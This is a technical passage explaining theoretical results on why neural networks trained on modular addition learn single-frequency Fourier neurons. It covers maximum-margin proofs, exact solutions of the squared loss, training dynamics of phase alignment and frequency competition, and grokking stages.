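The minimum width is 24 neurons for p = 7 and 280 for p = 71. The proof needs this width only to build a network that reaches the maximum margin. No quadratic network of any width can exceed that margin, but a narrower one might fall short of it, in which case the theorem does not describe its weights. Memana points out that the theorem does not cover the single-neuron counterexample for this reason.

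### Replacing the worst case with averages

The margin is hard to maximize directly because it depends on the worst table entry and the strongest wrong answer there, and both can change whenever the weights change. Morwani and colleagues replace both with averages.

The lowest mark in a class cannot be higher than the class average. Suppose we can show that no class could average more than 80 on a test, and we then find a class in which every student scored 80. The highest possible lowest mark must then be 80. In the proof, the students are the p² entries of the addition table, each with equal weight. At each entry, the average of the p − 1 wrong logits takes the place of the highest one. Call the right logit minus the average wrong logit, averaged over the table, the network's average lead. For every network of norm 1,

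margin ≤ average lead ≤ highest average lead that any network can reach.

A network has the maximum margin if it turns both inequalities into equalities, which requires the highest possible average lead, the same margin at every table entry, and equal logits for all the wrong answers at each entry. Morwani and colleagues call such a network and the weighting of the examples a certificate pair. They guessed equal weights because the task is symmetric. For a less symmetric task, the right weights might be uneven and harder to find.

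The average lead is easier to handle than the margin because it is a sum of contributions from the neurons. A neuron of length r contributes r³ times as much as the same neuron scaled to length 1. When the network has norm 1, the values of r³ add up to 1, so its average lead is a weighted average of the average leads of its rescaled neurons. It is therefore highest when every neuron with nonzero weights, once rescaled, has the highest possible average lead, however the r³ values are distributed.

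This step depends on the choice of norm. Under the L2 norm, a network would get the highest average lead by putting all its weight into one neuron. No single neuron can solve the task, so the two inequalities could not both hold with equality, and the certificate would fail.

### Why a neuron keeps one frequency

It remains to find the best single neuron. Its contribution to the logit for c is

(u(a) + v(b))² w(c) = u(a)² w(c) + v(b)² w(c) + 2 u(a) v(b) w(c).

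The first term adds nothing to the average lead because, on average, it adds the same amount to the right answer as to the wrong ones. If a stays fixed while b runs through all the numbers, the right answer a + b also runs through all of them, and so does any answer a fixed distance from it. The second term drops out in the same way, leaving only the product of all three lists.

The next step is to write each list as a sum of waves. Let Aₖ, Bₖ and Cₖ be the amplitudes of u, v and w at frequency k. A product of three waves contributes to the average lead only if all three have the same frequency, since otherwise it averages to zero over the table. The result is

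average lead = p / (2(p − 1)) · Σ Aₖ Bₖ Cₖ cos(φᵤ + φᵥ − φ_w),

where the sum runs over the frequencies 1 to (p − 1)/2, each with its own three phases. Morwani and colleagues write the same sum as products of three Fourier coefficients.

Phase alignment follows because the lead is highest when every cosine equals 1, and changing the phases to achieve this does not change the length of any weight list.

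A wave of amplitude A adds pA²/2 to the neuron's squared length, and this contribution is called the wave's energy. When the neuron has length 1, the energies of all the waves in the three lists add up to 1, so increasing one wave's amplitude leaves less energy for the others. For a given total energy at one frequency, the product AₖBₖCₖ is largest when the three amplitudes are equal, which is why the theorem has a single A.

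The remaining question is how to divide the energy among frequencies. The benefit is a product of three amplitudes, while the cost grows only with the square of the amplitude, so concentration pays. Suppose a neuron spreads its energy equally over n frequencies. Each amplitude shrinks by a factor of √n, and each product of three amplitudes shrinks by n√n. There are n such products, so the total falls to 1/√n of its single-frequency value. For p = 71:

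| Frequencies in the neuron | Each product, relative to one frequency | Total, relative to one frequency | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00046 |
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.707 | 0.00033 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.00023 |
| 35 | 0.0048 | 0.169 | 0.000078 |

A neuron that splits its energy unequally between frequencies also falls short of the maximum margin. With 90% at one frequency and 10% at another, it reaches 0.885 of the maximum. Any constant part of the weights increases their norm without increasing the margin. The best neurons are therefore exactly the aligned single-frequency ones, and all frequencies do equally well.

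### Why the network uses every frequency

The pressure toward a single frequency applies within each neuron but not across neurons, because the L2,3 norm does not depend on how the neurons divide the total. Requiring equal logits for all the wrong answers forces the network to use every frequency.

If all the neurons had the same frequency, the right answer would lead by only 0.0039 at p = 71, with the peak of the cosine scaled to 1. Adding the cosines of all 35 frequencies gives every wrong answer the same score of −0.5, as it did for p = 7, and widens the gap to 35.5. That is about 1.01 for each frequency, some 260 times more than one frequency provides alone. (The paper's appendix gives the wrong answers a score of 0 instead of −0.5, but the proof needs only that they are equal.)

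To show that the neurons can produce these cosines without any leftover terms, Morwani and colleagues expand the score for one frequency. Writing cos a for cos(2πka/p) and so on,

cos(a + b − c) = cos a cos b cos c − sin a sin b cos c + sin a cos b sin c + cos a sin b sin c.

Two neurons can compute each of the four products, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. For the first product, one neuron has all three phases at zero. The other has a phase of zero for u and half a turn for v and w, which flips the signs of v and w. Both neurons satisfy the alignment rule, and their x² and y² terms cancel when their outputs are added. Eight neurons for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies gives the theorem's width of 4(p − 1).

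This is only one network with the maximum margin, but the two inequalities also imply that every other one uses all the frequencies. Both inequalities must be equalities for any network with the maximum margin, so at each table entry all the wrong logits are equal and the right one is higher by exactly the margin. Apart from an offset shared by all answers, the logits therefore form a one-hot list, which contains every frequency with equal strength. Each neuron can contribute only its own frequency to this list, so a network with no neuron of frequency 12, for instance, could not produce the 12th component.

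The same argument determines how much each frequency contributes. All Fourier components of a one-hot vector have equal magnitude, so the sum of r³ over the neurons of each frequency must be 2/(p − 1), or 1/35 for p = 71. The number of neurons can differ between frequencies. The theorem does not apply to the ReLU transformers of Nanda and colleagues, which relied on only a handful of frequencies.

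For the networks it covers, the theorem also determines what the layers after the first compute. Once the offset is gone, the logits depend only on a + b, without the extra peaks at 2a and 2b that He and colleagues calculated for shared input weights.

### Why the lookup table loses

The lookup table in the paper's Appendix D, which has two neurons for each pair of inputs, satisfies two of the three requirements for the maximum margin. Its margin is the same at every entry, and its wrong answers all have equal logits. Its phases are also aligned, and it falls short only because each neuron spreads its energy over all the frequencies.

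Its best margin is easy to calculate. Each pair of neurons adds 4xyz to one right logit, where x, y and z are the sizes of the three nonzero weights. For neurons of length 1, the product xyz is largest when the three weights are equal, at 1/(3√3). Sharing the norm equally among the 2p² neurons gives a margin of

2 / (3√3 · p²).

At p = 71 the lookup table's margin is 0.000076, about a sixth of the maximum. Spreading the energy over 35 frequencies reduces the margin by a factor of √35 = 5.92, and the constant part of the one-hot lists reduces it by another 2%. The disadvantage grows roughly as √(p/2), so it is only a factor of 2.2 at p = 7. For the correct answer to lead by 10 at every entry of the p = 71 table, the network of waves needs a sum of r³ of about 21,700, while the lookup table needs about 131,000.

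Waves do better because each wave neuron helps with every entry of the table, whereas each pair of lookup neurons helps with only one.

The comparison below covers three networks at p = 71, each with an L2,3 norm of 1. The one-frequency network uses the eight neurons constructed above.

| Network | Average lead | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| One frequency per neuron, all 35 frequencies | 0.00046 | 0.00046 |
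| One frequency throughout | 0.00046 | 0.0000018 |
| Lookup table | 0.000076 | 0.000076 |

The first and second networks have the same average lead, so an argument based on averages would explain why neurons specialize but not why the network needs many frequencies.

### What training reaches in practice

Since no theorem guarantees that gradient descent finds the maximum margin here, Morwani and colleagues tested whether it does. They trained a quadratic network with 500 neurons on the full table for p = 71 for 40,000 steps, using cross-entropy and an L2,3 penalty of strength 0.0001. They doubled the learning rate ten times during the first 10,000 steps, from 0.05 to 51.2, because the gradient shrinks rapidly as the loss falls.

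The normalized margin approached the predicted maximum. Edelman and colleagues also measured the share of each neuron's input-weight strength at its strongest frequency. These shares varied widely at the start of training, but by the end they were almost exactly 1 for all neurons. The neurons were spread almost evenly over all 35 frequencies. Edelman and colleagues report that the margin also approached its predicted value at p = 23.

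This is strong evidence for the theorem, because the formula for the margin has no adjustable constants and the network reached the predicted value from a random start. But the test used the activation and penalty for which Morwani and colleagues proved the theorem. When they trained ReLU networks with an ordinary L2 penalty, the neurons came close to single frequencies but did not quite reach them. The theorem also describes only the end of training, not how the weights get there or which neuron takes which frequency. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) lists margin maximization among several accounts of Fourier features and treats a precise explanation of their emergence as an open problem.

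### More than two inputs

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of k numbers, (a₁ + … + aₖ) mod p. Their network raises each neuron's summed input to the power k instead of squaring it. Its degree is k + 1, so they use the L2,k+1 norm, which adds up the lengths of the neurons to the power k + 1. With at least 2^(2k−2) · (p − 1) neurons, the maximum margin is

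2 · k! / ((2k + 2)^((k+1)/2) · (p − 1) · p^((k−1)/2)).

Each neuron again has a single frequency, its output phase equals the sum of its k input phases, and the network uses every frequency. Setting k = 2 recovers Morwani and colleagues' formula and width.

The proof follows the same steps, but the lead of a neuron is now a sum of products of k + 1 amplitudes. The cost still grows with the square of the amplitude, so spreading the energy over n frequencies reduces the lead to 1/n^((k−1)/2) of its maximum. More inputs therefore mean stronger pressure toward a single frequency, but also a much wider network:

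| Inputs k | Sufficient width at p = 47 | Lead of a neuron split equally between two frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 71% |
| 3 | 736 | 50% |
| 4 | 2,944 | 35% |
| 5 | 11,776 | 25% |

The width grows because the cosine of a longer sum expands into more products, and each product takes more neurons to compute. For k = 4, the construction uses 128 neurons per frequency. Li and colleagues note that fewer may be enough.

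They tested the case k = 4 and p = 47 with 2,944 neurons, training on half of the 4.9 million possible inputs. The trained input weights were cosines, nearly all of each neuron's strength lay at one frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over all 23 frequencies. They found similar results for three and five inputs. The theorem assumes the full table, so this test suggests that the result does not depend on training on every sum.

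Li and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers with 160 attention heads on sums of four numbers modulo 31. The matrices that determine how strongly each head connects one input number to another formed two-dimensional cosine patterns. No margin theorem covers this architecture, so the resemblance is at most suggestive.

When p = 2, adding k numbers is the parity problem: deciding whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. Morwani and colleagues applied their method to a harder version in which only k of n bits matter and the network must learn which ones. If the network has at least 2^(k−1) neurons, each raising its input to the power k, every maximum-margin solution ignores the irrelevant bits and gives the relevant ones weights of equal size. When they trained a network of 40 neurons on ten bits, four of them relevant, its weights took this form as its margin approached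 the predicted value.

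## Exact solutions of the squared loss and which of them training finds

The maximum-margin theorem does not cover networks trained on a squared loss, such as Gromov's. This loss is the squared difference between the logits and fixed targets, so finite weights can reach its minimum of zero. Many different networks reach it, including some that memorize the table. In *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, Tian (2024) developed an algebra for building exact solutions out of waves and found that about 95% of the structures produced by training match these solutions. Tian proves the algebraic results, but the explanation of why training ends at these solutions is partly heuristic.

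### How the loss separates by frequency

Tian studies a quadratic network with one hidden layer and separate weights for the two inputs. The targets are one-hot vectors, and the loss ignores any constant added to all the logits.

A single complex number, (A/2)e^(iφ), records both the amplitude and the phase of a wave A cos(ωa + φ). Let Uₖ and Vₖ be these numbers for a neuron's two input lists at frequency k, and let Wₖ be the one for its output list, with the sign of the phase reversed. The product UₖVₖWₖ then has the angle φᵤ + φᵥ − φ_w, so it is a positive number exactly when the phases align. Let Rₖ be the sum of these products over all the neurons. With the logits divided by 2p, Tian's formula for the loss on the full table can be rearranged as

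loss = (1/p) · Σ ( |1 − Rₖ|² + leftoversₖ ),

where k runs from 1 to p − 1, so that each real wave counts twice. The leftovers are squares of other sums of triple products, such as the sum of Uₖ²Wₖ, which adds an unwanted wave in 2a to the logits.

The loss is zero if every Rₖ is 1 and all the other sums are 0. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because some of the other sums can cancel. An exact solution must use every frequency. At p = 7, a network with all weights at zero has a loss of 6/7, and each frequency that it fits perfectly removes 2/7.

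The formula constrains only sums over neurons, so the loss alone cannot explain why each trained neuron has a single frequency and aligned phases.

### Building an exact solution

Tian combines sets of neurons in two ways. Addition places two sets side by side in one network. Multiplication creates one new neuron for each pair of neurons drawn from the two sets, so a set of three and a set of two produce six. Each new neuron's coefficients are the products of the coefficients in its pair.

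Adding two networks adds their values for each sum of triple products, and multiplying the networks multiplies those values. A sum that is zero for either network is therefore zero for their product, so multiplying two networks that each remove some of the leftovers can remove all of them.

Take one frequency and let μ = e^(2πi/3), a third of a turn. In the first set, the three neurons have all their coefficients equal to 1, μ and μ² respectively. In the second set, one neuron has the coefficients (1, 1, 1) for U, V and W, and the other has (1, −1, −1). A bar means that the phase is reversed:

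| Sum over the neurons | Three-neuron set | Two-neuron set | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| UVW (the useful sum) | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| ŪVW, UV̄W and UVW̄ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| U²W and V²W | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ū²W and V̄²W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| \|U\|²W and \|V\|²W | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the useful sum is nonzero. Dividing all the coefficients by the cube root of 6 makes it 1. Tian uses polynomials to find sets like the first one systematically. The first set's three neurons correspond to the terms of x² + x + 1, which is zero at μ and μ².

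For p = 3 there is only one frequency, so these six neurons solve the whole task. Three of them have the following weights, all multiplied by 1.10:

| u | v | w |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −½, −½) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, −½, −½) |
| (−½, −½, 1) | (−½, −½, 1) | (−½, 1, −½) |
| (−½, 1, −½) | (−½, 1, −½) | (−½, −½, 1) |

The other three are copies with the signs of v and w reversed, so the squares of u and v cancel. On the input (2, 2), the logits for 0, 1 and 2 are −2, 4 and −2, so the right answer, 1, scores highest. Dividing by 2p = 6 gives −⅓, ⅔ and −⅓, which is the one-hot target minus its average.

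Larger moduli need such a set for each frequency. When Tian trained a network of 20 neurons at p = 7, each of the three frequencies ended up with six neurons. After Tian removed the loss terms for waves in a single input, each frequency ended up with three, as expected from the algebra.

Four neurons per frequency almost give an exact solution, leaving only the |U|²W and |V|²W terms uncancelled. These terms favor certain answers regardless of the input. One six-neuron set can cancel them for all the other frequencies if its output weights also have components at those frequencies. An exact solution can therefore include a few neurons with more than one frequency, and Tian observed this correction in a small trained network.

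Memorization is also an exact solution. It needs one neuron per pair rather than the two in the lookup table, because the squares of u and v add the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change this loss.

| Exact solution | Neurons | p = 7 | p = 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six neurons for one frequency, four for each of the others | 2p | 14 | 254 |
| Six neurons for every frequency | 3(p − 1) | 18 | 378 |
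| Memorization | p² | 49 | 16,129 |

Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025), in *Learning words in groups*, use tensor rank to study the number of neurons. They represent the task as a tensor, here a table with three indices, one for each input and one for the answer. Its rank is the smallest number of products of three lists that add up to the table.

### The 95% result

Tian trained networks of 512 neurons at p = 23, 71 and 127, with five random starts for each modulus. Each run used 90% of the table, a weight decay of 0.00005 and 10,000 passes of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

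To compare the results with the constructions, Tian discarded coefficients below about 0.05 at each frequency. This usually left four or six neurons. Tian then searched through every ordering of those neurons for two smaller sets whose product gave the trained coefficients. A set counted as a match if its factors differed from the constructed ones by less than about 10% of their norm.

About 95% of the trained sets could be factored, and about 98% of those matched a construction. Those that could be factored divide as follows:

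| p | Four neurons | Six neurons | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| 71 | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| 127 | 83% | 16% | 1% |

These percentages count the group of neurons at each frequency as one solution, rather than counting whole networks. The matching also allows some freedom, because the constructions work for a range of phases. But the number of neurons is a demanding test, because at p = 23 the 512 neurons were enough for 46 per frequency, and training left only four or six per frequency active.

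The algebra does not fully predict which solutions training finds. Some valid constructions never appeared in training, and certain phases appeared much more often than others, even where the loss is the same for all of them. Tian does not explain either fact.

A network also needs fewer neurons to give the right answers than to fit the targets exactly. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) reports that a trained network at p = 47 needs only about a sixth as many neurons as the 184 in an exact solution with eight per frequency, which is too few for even two neurons at each frequency.

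### Weight decay and width

Tian's argument against large solutions starts from an exact solution that is the product of a smaller exact solution and some other set. A theorem states that a path of zero-loss networks connects the two and that the smaller one has less total squared weight, so weight decay should favor it. However, the proof compares the weights only at the ends of the path, so it doesn't show that they shrink all the way along it or that gradient descent follows it.

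The theorem also does not cover memorization, because Tian has not proved that such a path leads from the memorizing solution to a smaller one. The sizes of the weights still support the claim. At p = 71, the squared weights of the memorizing network sum to 9.4 times those of the network with six neurons per frequency, and this ratio grows as p^(2/3). Using four neurons for a frequency instead of six reduces the sum by another 13%, not counting the correction in the shared set. In the experiments, stronger weight decay shifted the counts toward fewer neurons per frequency, until it drove all the weights to zero.

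Weight decay can also account for phase alignment. Misaligned neurons partly cancel in Rₖ, so they need larger weights to bring it to 1.

A second theorem covers very wide networks, in which each Rₖ rises independently toward 1, roughly as 1 − e^(−t), where t is a suitably scaled training time. Changing one weight usually changes many sums of triple products at once, but at a random start these side effects have random phases in different neurons and average out as the width goes to infinity. The proof applies only at the start of training and to a simplified loss without the terms from u² and v². In a network of 1,024 neurons at p = 23, the useful sums roughly followed the shape of this curve but oscillated before settling.

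Wang and Wang (2025), in *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training*, tried to extend this independence to all of training. They replace the list of neurons with a probability distribution over possible neurons, as if there were infinitely many, so Tian's sums become averages. Addition and multiplication still work. According to their theorem, each average moves independently toward its target if the weights start from a normal distribution and training treats all directions in weight space alike.

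Wang and Wang acknowledge that ordinary networks do not meet the condition on directions and suggest designing the network to enforce it. This cannot work for modular addition. The condition implies that reversing the signs of all of a neuron's weights must reverse the direction in which training moves it. But the gradient of a product of three weights consists of products of two, which stay the same when all the signs reverse. Both can be true only if the gradient is zero, which it is not at a random initialization, so the theorem does not explain how these networks learn.

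### An energy function for each neuron

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, studied the training process rather than the finished solutions. At first the hidden neurons barely change, and the network memorizes the training data by learning output weights on the neurons' random responses. Once the fit is good, the gradient reaching the hidden layer is roughly proportional to the weight decay, so without weight decay the hidden neurons would stop learning.

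In Tian's runs at p = 71, networks with 2,048 neurons trained on 40% of the table generalized with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay. Gromov's networks did generalize without it. A useful gradient also reaches the hidden layer early in training, before the output weights fit the data, and Tian argues that a large learning rate let Gromov's networks learn from it.

If weight decay sets the speed of learning in the hidden layer, halving it should roughly double the time to generalization. Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, repeated the experiment and found this pattern at low values. Accuracy on held-out pairs passed 50% after about 101 passes at a decay of 0.0002, 174 at 0.0001 and 312 at 0.00005. A single run at 0.00001 took 1,527 passes. Raising the decay to 0.0005 did not speed up generalization further.

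While the hidden neurons learn independently, each one climbs an energy function. For each answer c, add up the neuron's activations over all pairs with that answer, and call the total T(c). The energy is

E = ½ Σ (T(c) − average T)².

A neuron's energy is high if the neuron responds more strongly to some answers than to others. When the two input lists have a combined length of 1, a wave neuron has an energy of p/4, or 1.75 at p = 7. (Tian gives p/16 because the proof drops a factor of 2, which does not affect the location of the maxima.) A memorizing neuron with one-hot weights has an energy of 0.43 at p = 7. At p = 71, the wave neuron's energy is 36 times the memorizing neuron's.

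Tian proved that for quadratic neurons trained on the full table, with an odd modulus, every local maximum has a single frequency. If a neuron divides its squared length among several frequencies in shares that add up to 1, its energy is at most p/4 times the sum of the squared shares. An even split between two frequencies therefore halves this limit. If a single-frequency neuron moves a small share ε to another frequency, it loses energy proportional to ε and regains only an amount proportional to ε². The maxima are equally high for all frequencies, so the one a neuron reaches depends on where it starts. For the cross-entropy loss, He et al. describe this competition with neuron-level equations.

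The energy does not depend on the two input phases, but it helps explain the output phase. For a wave neuron, T(c) is a wave over the answers, and its phase is the sum of the input phases, φᵤ + φᵥ. If the neurons' activations are nearly uncorrelated, each neuron's best output weights are proportional to T(c) minus its average, so their phase is also φᵤ + φᵥ.

Tian's derivation of independent learning is approximate because it assumes that all pairs of inputs overlap about equally. Two entries of the addition table actually overlap by half if they share a number in the same position and not at all otherwise. In the runs at p = 71, the activations stayed close to uncorrelated, with errors of up to 8%. The theory does not predict how long each stage lasts.

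### How much data the peaks need

When the network trains on only part of the addition table, the energy function changes and its single-frequency peaks may disappear. Tian proved that, with high probability, the peaks remain if the number of randomly chosen training pairs is at least a constant times p log p. Since the table has p² entries, the required fraction shrinks as p grows. The theorem does not specify the constant, but the boundary between memorization and generalization in Tian's experiments followed the predicted curve.

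Training may not reach these peaks even when they survive. At p = 127, training on 20% of the table, Adam found Fourier solutions at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002. At 0.005 it found solutions with much higher energy that did not generalize. Tian argues that scarce data create high peaks for memorization, and that small steps keep a neuron near the lower Fourier peak where it started. Tian proved that memorization is the only maximum in the extreme case where all the training pairs have the same answer.

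### How neurons come to cover all the frequencies

If every neuron maximized the same energy function throughout training, the network might not learn all the frequencies. Tian proved that once a quadratic network has learned some of them, the gradient changes so that only the missing frequencies still have peaks. Neurons with similar activations also tend to push each other apart. Xu checked the sign of this effect on the 200 most similar pairs of neurons and found that it agreed with Tian's formula 86.5% of the time after 50 passes and 98.5% after 300. These percentages do not measure how strongly the repulsion shapes the weights, because the sign rule is an algebraic identity and Xu used an approximation to check it.

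## How frequencies compete inside one neuron during training

Tian's energy function shows where a neuron can end up under a squared loss, but it doesn't show much about how the frequencies in its random starting weights grow or shrink during training. He et al. worked this out for the cross-entropy loss. While all the weights are small, each frequency in each neuron grows independently, at a speed that depends on its size and on how well its phases align. The frequency that starts with the best combination of size and alignment outgrows the rest. Their proofs cover only early training on the full addition table. Wang et al. later extended the equations to weight decay, missing data and wrong labels.

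### Why small weights separate the neurons

He et al. analyze squaring neurons that use the same input weights u for both numbers, so each neuron adds (u(a) + u(b))² w(c) to the logit for c. If 512 such neurons start with all weights between −0.02 and 0.02, each logit is at most 512 × 0.04² × 0.02 ≈ 0.016 in magnitude. With p = 23, the softmax then gives every answer a probability within about 3% of 1/23.

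Under cross-entropy, training pushes each logit up or down by the difference between its target (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others) and its current probability. While the probabilities are nearly uniform, the push is close to 1 − 1/p on the right logit and −1/p on each wrong one. These values don't depend on the other neurons' outputs, so each neuron trains independently. This independence ends once the network starts to get answers right, because the push on the logits for those inputs then weakens for all the neurons at once.

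The same approximation connects early training to the maximum-margin theorem. For small logits, the average loss is roughly

log p − (p − 1)/p · (average lead),

where the average lead of the right logit over the wrong ones is the quantity that Morwani and colleagues maximized at a fixed norm. As He and colleagues point out, early gradient descent on the ordinary loss increases the same quantity, with no penalty on the weights and no need to wait for the margin to settle late in training.

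The link covers only half of the margin theorem, because the average lead favors neurons that specialize in one frequency but doesn't favor the use of every frequency across the network. He and colleagues attribute the use of every frequency to random initialization.

### The growth and alignment equations

Consider one frequency in one neuron, and write its part of the weights as

u(a) = α cos(ωa + φ), w(c) = β cos(ωc + ψ).

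The push on w(c) is the neuron's total output over the p table entries whose answer is c, minus the average of this total over all answers. When we expand the square, the terms u(a)² and u(b)² drop out, as they did in the margin proof. The cross term is

2u(a)u(b) = α² cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ) + α² cos(ω(a − b)).

Its second part sums to zero, because a − b takes every value once among the entries with a given answer. The first part is the same at all p of these entries, which leaves

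push on w(c) = pα² cos(ωc + 2φ).

A similar calculation for the input list gives

push on u(a) = 2pαβ cos(ωa + ψ − φ).

Both pushes are waves of the frequency that produced them. Products of waves with different frequencies sum to zero over the full table, so the frequencies within a neuron do not affect one another either. Training the network therefore splits into many small independent problems, one for each frequency in each neuron.

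When a small wave is added to a larger one of the same frequency, the part that is in phase changes the amplitude, and the part that is a quarter turn out of phase shifts the phase. The push on w is out of phase with w by

D = 2φ − ψ,

the phase misalignment. (This is φᵤ + φᵥ − φ_w for shared input weights.) Splitting both pushes in this way gives three equations:

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

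dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

Time here is measured along gradient flow on the loss summed over the table. The third equation has a minus sign inside the brackets in the paper's main text, but the derivation in the appendix gives a plus.

Under the third equation, D moves toward zero from any starting value except exactly 180°, and it moves faster when the magnitudes are larger. Under the first two, the magnitudes grow whenever D is below 90°, and they grow faster as D gets smaller, so alignment and growth speed each other up. Growth also compounds, because the input magnitude grows at a rate of 2pβ cos D times its current value. A frequency that starts with D above 90° shrinks until D falls to 90°, then takes as long to regain its starting size as it took to shrink.

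Two combinations of the variables stay constant: α² − 2β² and α²β sin D. If both magnitudes start at κ and the output magnitude has grown to rκ, then

sin D = sin D₀ / (r(2r² − 1)),

where D₀ is the initial misalignment. By the time the output magnitude has doubled, sin D is 14 times smaller than at the start. The phases can therefore align while the weights are still small enough for the equations to hold.

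For a frequency that starts perfectly aligned, the equations reduce to dβ/dt = p(2β² − κ²). The solution does not just grow exponentially but becomes infinite at the finite time

ln(1 + √2) / (√2 pκ) ≈ 0.62/(pκ).

In actual training, the weights don't become infinite, because the equations stop applying once the growing logits make the probabilities uneven. The divergence time is still a convenient measure of how quickly a frequency develops.

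### A race between two frequencies

Solving the equations for other initial misalignments, with both magnitudes again starting at κ, gives these divergence times:

| Initial misalignment | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence time, in units of 1/(pκ) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.23 |

Suppose a neuron has two frequencies of equal size, one misaligned by 30° and the other by 60°. Their output magnitudes grow as follows:

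| Time, in units of 1/(pκ) | 30° frequency: size | Its misalignment | 60° frequency: size | Its misalignment | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | κ | 30° | κ | 60° | 1.0 |
| 0.374 | 2κ | 2.0° | 1.8κ | 5.4° | 1.1 |
| 0.535 | 5κ | 0.1° | 3.6κ | 0.5° | 1.4 |
| 0.585 | 10κ | under 0.1° | 5.6κ | 0.1° | 1.8 |
| 0.630 | 100κ | under 0.1° | 11.3κ | under 0.1° | 8.9 |

Both frequencies are almost perfectly aligned long before either dominates. The 60° frequency loses because it spent the early part of training rotating into alignment, and accelerating growth magnifies this small delay. When the winning frequency diverges, the 60° frequency has reached only 12.7κ.

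Larger initial magnitudes can make up for worse alignment, because multiplying both of a frequency's magnitudes by some factor divides its divergence time by the same factor. If the 60° frequency starts at 1.5κ, it diverges at 0.45/(pκ), when the better-aligned frequency has reached only 2.8κ. An initial advantage of just over 6% would have been enough for the 60° frequency to diverge first.

He and colleagues proved that if all the frequencies in a neuron start at exactly the same size with random phases, the one with the smallest initial misalignment wins with high probability, and it dominates the others within a time of order log p/(pκ). In an accompanying article, they conclude that alignment rather than magnitude decides the winner. That is true when the sizes start equal, but with normally distributed starting weights they typically differ by much more than 6%, so size will often matter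 more than phase.

The simplified equations also have to stay valid long enough for one frequency to dominate, and they hold only while the output probabilities are close to uniform. In the network of 512 neurons starting at 0.02, with neurons spread evenly over the frequencies and phases, a tenfold growth in every neuron's output magnitude would put the right answer's logit about 4 above most wrong ones, making the probabilities far from uniform. By then, the leading frequency in the example above is only 1.8 times as large as the runner-up. The equations can thus identify the leading frequency without fully explaining why the others end up near zero. A smaller starting magnitude gives the gap more time to widen while the equations still hold. Otherwise, a later part of training must bring the other frequencies close to zero.

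### What He and colleagues proved and observed

Two further theorems describe neurons that start with a single frequency. The first shows that the other frequencies stay negligible during the early stage, while the weights remain within a constant factor of their starting size. It requires κ to be small compared with M^(−1/3), which is 0.125 for a network of M = 512 neurons. The second shows that the misalignment goes to zero, but its proof leaves out the small errors of the uniform-probability approximation.

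The second theorem also shows that if the input and output phases start out random, independent and uniform, each stays uniform across the neurons, even as the two become locked together within every neuron. This spread around the circle is necessary for the unwanted terms to cancel.

Random initialization also spreads the winning frequencies evenly, on average, over the 11 that exist at p = 23. To test how much it matters that a network covers all of them, He and colleagues built networks of 128 neurons by hand, with the same scale for every neuron. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11.

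They also tracked how frequencies competed inside a squaring neuron with small random starting weights at p = 23. Frequency 7, which had the smallest initial misalignment, became clearly larger than the other ten after about 1,000 steps. When they varied the starting size and misalignment and trained for 10,000 steps each time, the frequencies that started large and well aligned ended up largest. Those that started close to half a turn out of alignment remained tiny, whatever their starting size. In neurons that started with one frequency at κ = 0.02, the magnitudes stayed nearly flat until the phases had aligned, then grew rapidly from around step 4,000.

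He and colleagues used ReLU in their main network, and these theorems do not apply to ReLU. They report that squaring neurons often train badly because the few with the best initial alignment grow so fast that they dominate the output before the others have developed. This is expected when growth diverges in finite time. In a ReLU neuron, each layer's weights grow at a rate proportional to the size of the other layer's weights, so growth is exponential and less uneven across neurons. The phases still aligned, but they took about 8,000 steps instead of 5,000, and multiples of the main frequency gained a little strength.

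To justify using squares in the theory, He and colleagues trained a ReLU network and then replaced its activation function without retraining. With squares or absolute values, the network still got every answer right. With the identity function or cubes, its accuracy fell to about 4%, chance level. ReLU is half the identity plus half the absolute value, and the identity part cancels when the phases are evenly spread. The test shows that the trained weights work with either ReLU or squares, but not that the weights develop the same way when trained with each.

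### Delayed generalization in three stages

The theorems assume the full table and no weight decay, but He and colleagues used the same measurements to study grokking. They trained the ReLU network on 75% of the table with a weight decay of 2.0 and divided the run into three stages.

The network memorizes its training pairs in about the first 2,200 steps. The frequencies compete much as before, but products of different frequencies no longer cancel exactly because some entries are missing. By the end of this stage, each neuron has a visible leading frequency but also considerable strength at others. In Tian's account of grokking, by contrast, the hidden neurons barely change while the network memorizes.

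Accuracy on the held-out pairs is already about 70% at this point, but this comes from symmetry rather than partial generalization. Both inputs share their weights, so the network must give (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer. About three quarters of the held-out pairs have their mirror image in the training data. The network gets these right, but He et al. found that it got all the remaining held-out pairs wrong. The symmetry also affects which training pairs the network memorizes first. By step 1,000 it had learned the pairs that appear in both orders, while its accuracy on those that appear in only one order had fallen to zero.

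Between roughly steps 2,200 and 10,000, the loss still makes the leading frequencies grow while weight decay removes the weaker ones. Accuracy on held-out pairs rises to about 95%. After that, the loss gradient is very small, the weights slowly shrink, and accuracy gradually approaches 100%.

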